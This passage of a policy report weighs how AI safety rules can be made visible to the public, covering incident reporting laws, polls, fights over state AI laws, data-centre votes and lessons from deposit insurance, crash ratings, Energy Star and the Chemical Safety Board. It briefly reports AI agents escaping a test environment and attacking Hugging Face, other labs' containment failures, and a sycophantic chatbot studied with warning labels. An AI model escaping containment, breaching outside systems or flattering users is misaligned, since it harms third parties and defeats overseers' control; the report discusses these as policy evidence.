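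The people NASA protects are also individuals who could lose their livelihoods. Their closest equivalents in AI are engineers who notice something alarming at work, and confidentiality makes obvious sense for them. An AI developer, by contrast, is legally required to report and faces a civil penalty if it doesn't. Secrecy could still make the company's lawyers more willing to count a borderline case as an incident, and it could make the report franker. That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than the aviation comparison is often used to suggest.

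A closer test of how organisations behave came in 2009. After geese disabled an airliner that then landed on the Hudson River, journalists asked for the FAA's records of bird strikes. The FAA proposed keeping them confidential because airports and airlines, which report most strikes voluntarily, might report fewer if the public could compare their records. After strong objections, the government released the database that April. By the FAA's figures, annual reports more than doubled over the following decade. The famous landing and the FAA's own campaigns must explain part of the increase, so publication may still have reduced reporting slightly, but it did not cause a collapse.

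Most confidentiality ends when an aircraft crashes. Operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which decides what to investigate and publishes its findings. To reduce legal risk, US law bars lawyers from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack lacked the board's independence, since the company under investigation chose the dates and the questions.

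A similar split for AI would publish near misses and employees' reports anonymously, and would require a public account naming the company when an AI system harms an outsider. The account could leave out the method and wait until the developer had fixed the weakness. Companies would lose some of the confidentiality they want, and they could fairly complain if only the candid ones suffered for it. Arnold and Llerena warn that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI could reasonably cite its own treatment as an example. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and pointed out that silence from the other laboratories did not mean they had had none. Requiring every company to publish would remove that penalty for candour, as secrecy would, while also informing the public.

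Arnold and Llerena support confidentiality for company secrets, but they think public argument improved everyone's understanding of the Hugging Face attack. Within days, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors were publicly asking how hard the test environment had been to escape and what instructions the agents had received. An official in Sacramento reading a short and plain statement would probably not have thought of all those questions.

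### Proposals to widen reporting

OpenAI opposed California's first attempt at an AI safety law in 2024 but now wants SB 53 to be stronger. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description closely. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta had not triggered the law either. Monitoring would make a company more likely to know about an escape, but the public would learn of it only if the law also required disclosure.

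In Congress, the main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is reworking it to expand safety incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than it is. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That would probably produce a stronger bill, but one that a later Republican majority could more easily disown.

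The Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to quickly investigate the causes of incidents and brief Congress. The caucus could make reporting more visible than any statute has so far, since politicians who investigate an incident usually want people to know about it. But it will have no right to see the reports companies file with states unless state officials choose to send them to Congress.

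A federal reporting law could also reduce what the public sees. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law that is at least as strict as the state's, after which developers can comply by following the federal rules, even if those rules send nothing to California. The state's yearly summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so it would omit any that companies reported solely to the federal government. New York's legislators guarded against this by requiring developers to send the state a copy of their federal reports. In California, a regulation that few people would hear about could leave the summaries empty even as companies reported more incidents than before.

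## Public demand for AI rules and the fight over state laws

New York's requirement that developers send the state copies of their federal reports will help only if Congress leaves it in force. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to block or override state AI laws. Most of America's binding AI rules are state laws, so these attempts are a good test of whether anyone will defend a safeguard under threat.

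Campaigners for state laws can cite polls in which large majorities of Americans want AI regulated. But people who want regulation may not know which rules exist, or do anything to keep the ones they know about. Willingness to act is harder to measure than support or awareness, because telling an interviewer you would act takes no effort.

### Wanting rules

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a nationally representative Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to "maintain" rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9 per cent put speed first. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates the survey to September 2025 and reports that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of both Republicans and independents favoured keeping the rules. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation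 and had reason to pick favourable polls, but these figures are Gallup's.

The question's wording probably increased support. Gallup put AI safety and data security in the same question, so someone worried about stolen bank details would give the same answer as someone worried about a model that can hack a hospital. The word "maintain" implied that the government already had such rules, and keeping rules tends to sound safer than adding them. Few people would expect slower development to cost them money, either. A question that mentioned higher subscription prices might have produced a smaller majority, but it probably would not have reversed one of 80 to 9.

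Other polls asked about something closer to model testing. In the Gallup survey, 72 per cent said independent experts should run safety tests on AI products. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports an AI Policy Institute poll in which 73 per cent supported compulsory safety measures together with approval by a government board before a model's release. Seven per cent preferred no regulation of developers, and 20 per cent were unsure. A board that certifies that companies have accounted for extreme risks would be hard to dislike. It would also be much more powerful than CAISI, which cannot approve or block anything, so someone who wants such a board might not see a weaker CAISI as much of a loss.

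The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 US adult citizens in February and March 2026. Sixty-five per cent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. People can hold that view without knowing what the government has done.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 to find out which kinds of rule people want, with at least 2,000 respondents in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", people in all seven countries agreed on average, most strongly in China, the UK and the US. The study also included an experiment in which people had to choose, which is more informative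 because people often agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them.

Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and picked the one they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, which implies they picked such proposals about 56 per cent of the time and the others about 44. Putting government in charge made a difference of only roughly three points.

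People cared a fair amount about what the rules were for and much less about who ran them. That is discouraging for an institute that needs people to care whether it exists. These results suggest that many people would accept a government moving testing to an industry body if it promised that safety still came first. But people in Britain and the United States did prefer government to companies, and nobody asked them about tests of a model's hacking ability. They might be warier of letting companies run those tests on their own products.

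The study is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that publicity will make AI safety a partisan issue. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government predicted support for AI regulation, while people who knew more about AI supported it more. But Lundgren and Tallberg did their survey almost a year before the American elections, in which AI became a campaign issue.

### Knowing which rules exist

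There is less data on what the public knows. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues worked with the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 to survey online panels chosen to represent each country's population. The survey reached more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 70 per cent said AI needed regulation, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*.

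In KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025), 77 per cent of Australians believed AI regulation was necessary, but only 10 per cent were aware of any AI regulations or policies in their country. Thirty per cent thought current safeguards were sufficient. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample thought safeguards were sufficient without knowing of any AI rules. Perhaps they assumed that someone must be taking care of AI safety.

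Many of the other 90 per cent may have been right, because Australia had no general AI law at the time, only some voluntary guidance and older laws on subjects such as privacy. A low figure would mean more in the European Union, which has the AI Act, or in California.

A poll that asked Americans about CAISI and SB 53, and Britons about AISI, would be more useful here than another poll on whether AI needs rules. Some people claim to recognise any name on a list, so the pollster should include an invented institute. If 12 per cent said they had heard of CAISI and 10 per cent the invented one, real awareness would be close to zero. The pollster should then ask what each body does. They would also have to decide which of CAISI's names to use.

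Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that Americans' use of AI and how much they think they know about it both rose significantly over the past year. This growing familiarity won't necessarily win public defenders for AI safeguards, because someone can use a chatbot every day and never come across the people who test it.

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

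Its opponents had little in common. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors had sent another. Child-safety organisations feared losing state laws on harmful chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's 2024 law against unauthorised AI imitations of a performer's voice. AI safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, also opposed it.

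In the last days before the vote, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate. It would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and spared laws that some of these people were defending, the state laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as they did not burden AI too heavily. Critics said that this condition made the exemptions nearly worthless. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and helped to defeat the moratorium.

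The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. The outcome was in doubt a few days earlier, but once the deal collapsed, the moratorium was certain to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

No state law on reporting serious incidents at frontier developers was in force yet. Governor Newsom did not sign California's SB 53 until September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act was still waiting for Governor Hochul. AI safety groups were therefore defending the chance to pass such laws. Singers and parents had concrete protections to lose, and by helping to save them they also kept an incident reporting law possible, though most of them had probably never thought about one. The episode fits Leicht's concession that a mixed coalition can stop things without agreeing on much else.

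State officials had the steadiest motive to oppose a moratorium, since it would have taken away their own power. Like the governors who have protected Medicaid, they are an organised constituency with lawyers, staff and easy access to their state's members of Congress. Their interest covers every state AI law, including the ones no voter has heard of. But that interest is in keeping the power to legislate, and a governor can fight hard for that power and then repeal a testing rule at home.

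### What later attempts would have spared

The administration and its allies continued their effort after the Senate vote. The table draws mainly on Broadband Breakfast's account and its *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | What it would do to state AI laws | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Stop enforcement for ten years | The Senate removed it |
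| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Have the Justice Department challenge them, and withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | The department joined a fight over Colorado's law, which the state rewrote before any ruling |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Freeze state rules on AI development for three years | Too few Democrats accepted it |
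| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement | Treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal rules | The commission asked for comments |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new state duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

Most of those drafting federal limits on state AI laws seem to have learned from the first defeat which laws to leave alone. The December order told officials drafting a national law not to override state child-safety laws. The FRONTIER Act would preserve protections for minors, rules on people and firms that use AI, laws that apply to everyone, and states' control over their own purchasing. It would bar states from adding "new" duties in three areas, which cover nearly the same safeguards that the public may not see. Because the bar applies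 to new duties, SB 53 might stand as it is. But California could not then widen it, as OpenAI has proposed, to cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

This is the clearest sign in the American record that visible protections are safer than hidden ones. A politician who wants a national standard can placate parents by exempting children's laws, but no group of similar size needs placating over audits. The pattern also has an explanation that doesn't depend on political pressure. Frontier developers sell the same models in every state, so a single national audit makes sense, while a single national rule on school chatbots, for example, may not. The FRONTIER Act was also meant to replace the state duties with federal ones.

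Many state officials accept that division of labour. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, while Washington handled national and international risks. Keith's (2026) *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, took a similar position at a conference in December. He wanted states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

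Fiefia's own Utah bill would require AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back. He also objected to a three-year block on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Yet even he would leave the most serious dangers to Washington. If Congress then passed a weak law, or none, states would have given up their best argument for acting themselves.

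Colorado's AI Act of 2024 shows how testing rules can lose out to other interests. The law was meant to stop automated systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. The new law kept this visible protection but dropped much of the testing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

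Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about Colorado's law from the day he signed it, so preemption was only one of the pressures on him. The federal government's rules for its own use of AI changed in the opposite way from Colorado's law. Gaikwad and colleagues describe how agencies kept the list of systems but dropped the duty to notify people. The two cases suggest that legislators keep the requirements that are easiest for the regulated party to meet. A company can add a notice to a web page in an afternoon, and an agency can keep a spreadsheet of its systems without changing how it treats anyone.

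EPIC did object to the loss of tests in Colorado, and it responded to each federal move with public comments or articles. Other professional advocates also defend testing and safeguards against catastrophic risk. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the Great American AI Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Unions and consumer advocates attacked the same draft, but Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) presents the opposition mainly as a defence of consumer protections. CAISI also found its support among specialists.

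In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that overriding such laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but that figure rests on its own assumptions.

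On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan published an outline of the rewritten FRONTIER Act, which would leave state laws in force where they are more protective. She has not published the full text. Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress two weeks earlier, which must have strengthened her position. Much will depend on who decides which law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is clearly more protective than a federal deadline of 15 days. But if a state covered more kinds of incident and gave companies longer to report them, lawyers could argue either way for years. Few voters would follow that argument, and companies would have a strong incentive to fund it.

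### Votes against data centres

In November 2026, voters acted on AI at least indirectly, by restricting the data centers that house it. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press story, cites a count by Redbud Consulting of 47 local referendums in 12 states. Voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 where counting was complete. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

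Communities where residents had already organised against data centres were the most likely to hold a vote, so the 44 out of 45 figure overstates national opposition. Still, about three quarters of voters in the AP Voter Poll opposed a new data centre in their community, as did 76 per cent in NBC's exit poll.

The measures were about land, power and noise. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) describes 12 city charter amendments in Ohio that banned hyperscale facilities, the largest kind. The village of Perry instead requires developers to meet financial obligations tied to their promises of jobs and tax revenue, and those that accept tax breaks also face limits on size, noise and environmental effects. A vote for either kind of measure doesn't show whether the voter wants AI models tested before release. Most of the work that data centres do is ordinary cloud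 computing rather than AI.

A data centre meets Arnold's conditions about as well as anything in AI can. A resident can hear the fans, compare this year's electricity bill with last year's, and find out which councillors voted for the permit. In a Pew survey cited by FOX 2 Detroit, 58 per cent of adults disliked politicians who supported building data centres near them. Politicians seem to have noticed this opposition. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promoted his state as the "epicenter of AI development", but he announced a halt to new permits as opposition grew. He still lost. In Wisconsin, David Crowley at first opposed a moratorium on data centres, then supported one under pressure from his opponent, and won.

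People opposed data centres mostly for local reasons. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by survey researchers for Talking Points Memo, reports an August 2026 poll of 1,000 American adults in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Thirteen per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, including one respondent who wanted AI "better regulated" and "proven safe" before any massive deployment, which is close to a demand for testing.

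Distrust of AI may explain some of the other answers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed data centres. Voters who thought AI would help society were more open to them. People who dislike AI may look for reasons to object to data centres, but disputes over data centres may also have made people dislike AI.

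Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in the NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Lau and colleagues seem to cite the same poll as also covering AI in general, but Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. In the AP exit poll, the cost of living and government corruption mattered to far more voters.

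The August poll found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and background. But CBS News found that most Republican voters also opposed a data centre near them and still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. If noise and higher electricity bills don't persuade most Republicans to change sides, closing a testing office almost certainly won't.

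Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (May 2025) predicted that documented abuses, including privacy intrusions, biased algorithms, invented facts and security breaches, would turn public opinion and lead people to demand oversight. A backlash came, but its main target was data centres, which the article mentioned only in passing. The people who organised in 2026 did so over water and power, though Brookings may still turn out to be right about regulation.

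Companies have responded to voters' complaints. Shortly after the election, Infrastructure for America, a group that promotes data centres, published a "Good Actor Pledge" in which its members promised to be open with communities, pay for their own power, use less water and create local jobs. OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds. Visible grievances are supposed to draw responses like these, but none of the promises concerns testing models.

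The newly elected politicians could still turn the public mood into AI safeguards. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have full control of government in six more states, any of which could pass a law like SB 53. But Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs, found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races had been called supported stronger regulation of data centres or restrictions on them. A governor can keep a promise to protect the water supply without taking a position on AI incident reports.

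Researchers could measure how much such a position would matter by adapting Lundgren and Tallberg's method. They would show people pairs of invented candidates who differed at random in party and in whether they would allow a data centre nearby, repeal protections for children who use chatbots, or stop government testing of AI models. The results would show how many votes candidates lose by taking each position. Researchers could then repeat the experiment after telling half the sample what the testers had found, to see whether information alone increases the votes lost by candidates who would close a testing institute.

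## How other regulators made their work visible, and what AI safeguards could copy

A government that wanted to tell voters what its AI testers had found would have to decide how. Regulators in other fields have made their protections visible with a sign in banks, star ratings for cars, a label on appliances and films about chemical accidents. All four have reached large audiences, and the White House has recently tried to end two of them. Those attempts provide some evidence on whether the people who notice a programme are the ones who save it.

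Unlike AI testers, those regulators needed public awareness to do their jobs. Deposit insurance stops bank runs only if depositors know about it, and crash ratings influence only buyers who see them. A test that leads a developer to fix a model works just as well if nobody else hears of it, so officials can neglect publicity and still do their main job.

### A promise at the teller's window

Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933, after thousands of American banks had failed, and insured banks have displayed its sign since the 1930s. The current sign states that each depositor is insured for at least $250,000, backed by the US government. Customers can learn from it who protects their money and how much is covered, without having to imagine a bank run that never started.

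Britain also had a deposit insurance scheme in 2007, but few people knew about it. When news spread in September that the mortgage lender Northern Rock needed emergency support, customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The scheme covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90 per cent of the next £33,000, so better publicity would not have reassured everyone. The queues ended after the government guaranteed the deposits outright.

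Americans seem to notice the FDIC's sign without fully absorbing its message. In April 2023, a few weeks after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, 48 per cent of adults told Gallup they were very or moderately worried about the safety of their money in banks, although most households hold far less than the insured limit. This worry did not lead to a general bank run. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, but more than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the limit.

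Deposit insurance had powerful opponents at first. In 1933 the president of the American Bankers Association called the plan "unsound, unscientific, unjust and dangerous". Banks later found that the guarantee brought in deposits, and small banks especially value it because it helps them compete with large banks that customers expect the government to rescue. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that advisers to the incoming president had asked whether he could abolish the FDIC. But they discussed moving the insurance to the Treasury, which would have kept the guarantee.

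The FDIC sign protects the deposit guarantee much better than it protects the work behind it. In 2025 the FDIC planned to cut about a fifth of its staff, which includes the examiners who look for trouble in banks before they fail. Depositors could not have seen the difference at the teller's window.

### Stars on the price sticker

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began publishing crash-test results for new cars in the late 1970s and turned them into star ratings in the 1990s. Since 2007, carmakers have had to print the stars on the price sticker.

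*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, arguing that car buyers would never rely on manufacturers' own safety assessments. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, assign them to developers and collect fees from companies that opt in. The comparison slightly overstates the independence of American car regulation, because manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the legal minimum and the government checks only some of them afterwards. The star ratings supplement that system, and an AI rating could likewise supplement developers' own tests without an official having to approve each model.

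NHTSA buys the cars it rates from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer can't easily supply a specially strengthened one. Pre-deployment testers have to use whatever version of a model the developer gives them. They could copy NHTSA by also testing the public version a few weeks after release.

Carmakers improve their cars in response to crash tests, but sometimes only in the ways that are tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, started crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier. Many models did badly, and their makers strengthened them. Four years later the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one earned the top rating on both. AI developers could make the same mistake without intending to cheat, by training a model heavily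 against the attacks they expect testers to try.

Ratings also become less informative over time. By the late 2000s most new cars earned four or five stars, and NHTSA toughened its tests in 2010 so that the stars would distinguish between cars again. In 2025, after manufacturers asked for more time, NHTSA postponed its plan to rate newer technologies, such as automatic braking for pedestrians, by a year. Car buyers still saw stars on every sticker and had no reason to notice the delay.

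Nobody has seriously tried to abolish the government's star ratings for car safety in recent years, so it is hard to know whether drivers would defend them. If the government stopped rating cars, buyers would still have the insurers' ratings, which insurers pay for because safer cars mean smaller claims. Companies that insure against AI losses could rate models in the same way only if they had access before release, which developers currently give to very few outsiders.

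### A label that manufacturers wanted to keep

Almost 90 per cent of Americans recognise the blue Energy Star logo, according to Michigan Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026). The voluntary programme began in 1992. The Energy Department develops tests for appliances and other products, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the level they must reach, and manufacturers may put the logo on those that do.

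In May 2025 the EPA drafted a plan to end Energy Star, according to Manila Bulletin's *The consumer-friendly Energy Star program survived Trump* (2026). Although nearly everyone knew the label, it depended on a little-known budget line. Utility Dive reported that the president's budget request removed all funding for the Atmospheric Protection Program, the part of the EPA that runs Energy Star, although the administration had not said that it wanted to eliminate the label.

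Lee Zeldin, who heads the EPA, also doubted the benefits of Energy Star, which the agency estimates has saved Americans more than $500 billion in energy costs. He told Congress he expected that officials were "taking credit for a heck of a lot more than they should", though his staff had supported the figure with five pages of technical notes. Any such estimate depends on a judgement about which fridges people would have bought without the label, so part of the programme's benefit is unseen even though shoppers can see the label itself.

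In April 2025 more than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, advocacy groups and local governments signed a letter asking the administration to keep Energy Star. Opponents of closure included the property and construction industries, where President Trump has long-standing ties. In January 2026 Congress set aside about $33 million for the programme. The National Association of Manufacturers credited its own lobbying in *ENERGY STAR Program Gets EPA Funding for FY2026*. Lobbyists tend to exaggerate their successes, but the claim shows that manufacturers were happy to be associated with a government label.

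Companies had good commercial reasons to defend Energy Star. The logo helps to sell appliances because shoppers recognise it. Electricity companies use it to decide which products qualify for rebates, and federal law generally requires agencies to buy certified ones. Public recognition therefore probably helped to save the programme, even if few members of the public acted, because it gave companies something to lose. This route from visibility to loyalty is less direct than the one in Mettler's theory, but it may be easier for AI safeguards to copy.

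Energy Star's work still suffered. Staff losses slowed the certification of new products, but products that already had the label stayed in the shops, so most people probably noticed nothing. In April, ASHRAE (2026), a society of heating and cooling engineers, posted a letter in which a coalition of supporters thanked Congress for the money and pointed out that it was significantly less than it had been a decade earlier. On 3 March the EPA and the Energy Department had agreed to move most of the responsibility for the programme to the Energy Department. *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) reports that they completed the transition plan by September and that the department's record with a similar partnership encouraged one supporter. ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins* notes that the House Appropriations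 Committee nevertheless proposed to keep paying for the programme through the EPA.

### Films about chemical accidents

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates serious chemical accidents. It can't fine companies or order them to change anything, so its influence depends on people noticing its findings. Since 2007 it has put animated reconstructions of accidents on YouTube. Chemical Processing's *CSB's BP-Husky Safety Video Surpasses 500,000 Views* reports that the CSB's 106 videos have had more than 76 million views, an average of about 700,000 each. A film about a refinery fire that killed two brothers in Ohio passed half a million views in its first week. The channel grew from 364,000 subscribers in February 2025 to more than 429,000 in October 2026, while the White House was trying to close the agency.

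President Trump has proposed ending the CSB's funding six times since 2017, according to *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026). The White House considers the board "an unconstitutional independent agency" and thinks it duplicates the work of the EPA and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA. In KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026), Marty Cohen of the University of Washington disagrees. He says regulators look for broken rules, while the board tries to find out what went wrong, which may be something no rule covers.

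Each time, Congress has refused to close the board. For 2026 it kept the budget at $14 million, though the House had earlier proposed only $8.2 million. The same act funded Energy Star. It passed 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The act covered much more than these two programmes, so the margins are weak evidence of support for either.

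The board's most active defenders were people who use its findings at work. The National Society of Professional Engineers wrote that the decision followed pressure from engineers and safety professionals, and *CSB secures full FY26 funding*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals, describes a coalition that lobbied for it. *The Value of Vigilance and the Cost of Neglect*, an editorial from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains what these defenders would have lost. After a chemical release at a factory in 2020, the board's recommendation led to new guidance for manufacturers on running several hazardous operations at once. A safety bulletin on the same subject went to more than 40,000 subscribers. There is no sign of a comparable campaign among the board's YouTube viewers.

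On 26 May 2026, a tank that held 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) began investigating within a day. The following week, the House Appropriations Committee was due to consider cutting the CSB's budget to $8.2 million again. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reports that former board members warned the cut would hamper the Longview investigation. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the Democrat who represents the town, sat on the committee. Eight days after the disaster, the committee adopted her amendment to restore the full $14 million, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026).

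The Chemical Safety Board's videos had drawn tens of millions of views, but the House still proposed only $8.2 million for the agency two years in a row. The Longview implosion gave local people a reason to care about the board. They could identify it as the agency that would explain the deaths, and Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez as the politician who could vote for its budget. *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board's funding* (Dake, 2026) describes her as leading the effort. The videos may also have helped indirectly, perhaps by making the board easier to explain to her colleagues, but nobody has measured that.

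Mike Simpson, an Idaho Republican, chairs the House subcommittee responsible for the budgets of Energy Star and the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The Building Owners and Managers Association credits him with helping to save Energy Star, but his bill cut the CSB's budget. His office did not explain the cut. Energy Star may have fared better because builders and manufacturers supported it, while the CSB's supporters were mostly engineers.

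The restored money has not made the board secure either. President Trump has left three of its five seats empty. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its 2027 bill for the EPA and related agencies on 12 November. But Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills by the start of the fiscal year in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Congress was relying on a stopgap law that runs until 11 December.

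### What labels do to people's trust in AI

The closest AI equivalent to Energy Star would be a mark on chatbots and other products that had passed a test. Experiments with AI labels suggest that a mark might change people's opinions a little and their behaviour even less.

The preregistered study *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with a chatbot that was too eager to agree with its users. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three. The mildest label disclosed only that the system was AI, the next warned that it was sycophantic, and the strongest also described the effects sycophancy could have.

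The mildest label made no detectable difference. The label that warned of sycophancy reduced people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a person who saw the label would trust the chatbot's morals less than a person who saw no label about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 would be too small to matter much, and most of the effects they found on trust, objectivity and quality were below that. The labels had only a limited effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice.

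Unlike warnings, safety marks are meant to increase trust where it is deserved. Evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels made people trust AI more and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no such increase. This may be because a label helps only when people are unsure about a system. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which concerns certificates for automated investment advice, describes a tipping point above which a label adds nothing to trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* gives a slightly different version of the theory, in which labels work best on moderately trustworthy systems and less well at either extreme.

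If labels do most for the least trusted AI systems, a government mark would most help companies that people have reason to doubt. If labels work best for moderately trusted systems, the mark would help ordinary firms and do little for notorious ones. In either case, the best-known developers would have little reason to want a mark, though a testing institute needs their support most.

A mark would also have to be right nearly all the time. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that people's trust was fragile once a label turned out to be wrong. Safety testers are bound to miss some faults. People still trust a bank sign after banks fail because customers get their money back, but a mark on a chatbot would offer nothing comparable to someone the chatbot had harmed.

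### Five ways to show the work

The table compares five designs for AI, including a mark, with the three ways in which a safeguard can be invisible.

| Design | Unseen existence | Unseen source | Unseen benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary of each government test | Helps, mostly among journalists and organisations that buy AI | Solves | Helps a little, if it lists what the developer changed | Developers may share fewer models |
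| Register of problems fixed before release | Helps a little | Solves, if each entry names the testers | Helps most | Someone independent must check how serious each problem was |
| Public investigation with hearings | Solves for a while after an incident | Solves | Helps, by showing what could have prevented the harm | Investigators, and legal powers to question companies |
| Mark shown to users | Solves | Solves, if the government issues it | Does not help | Repeated retesting, and a risk of false reassurance |
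| Annual incident report | Helps a little | Solves | Barely helps | Low, though people can easily misread the totals |

Writing a summary takes little staff time. If an institute tested 20 models a year and two people spent two weeks on each summary, the work would take 80 person-weeks, or less than two full-time staff. Agreeing the wording with developers would take longer, though a fixed format would help because officials would not have to negotiate each summary from scratch.

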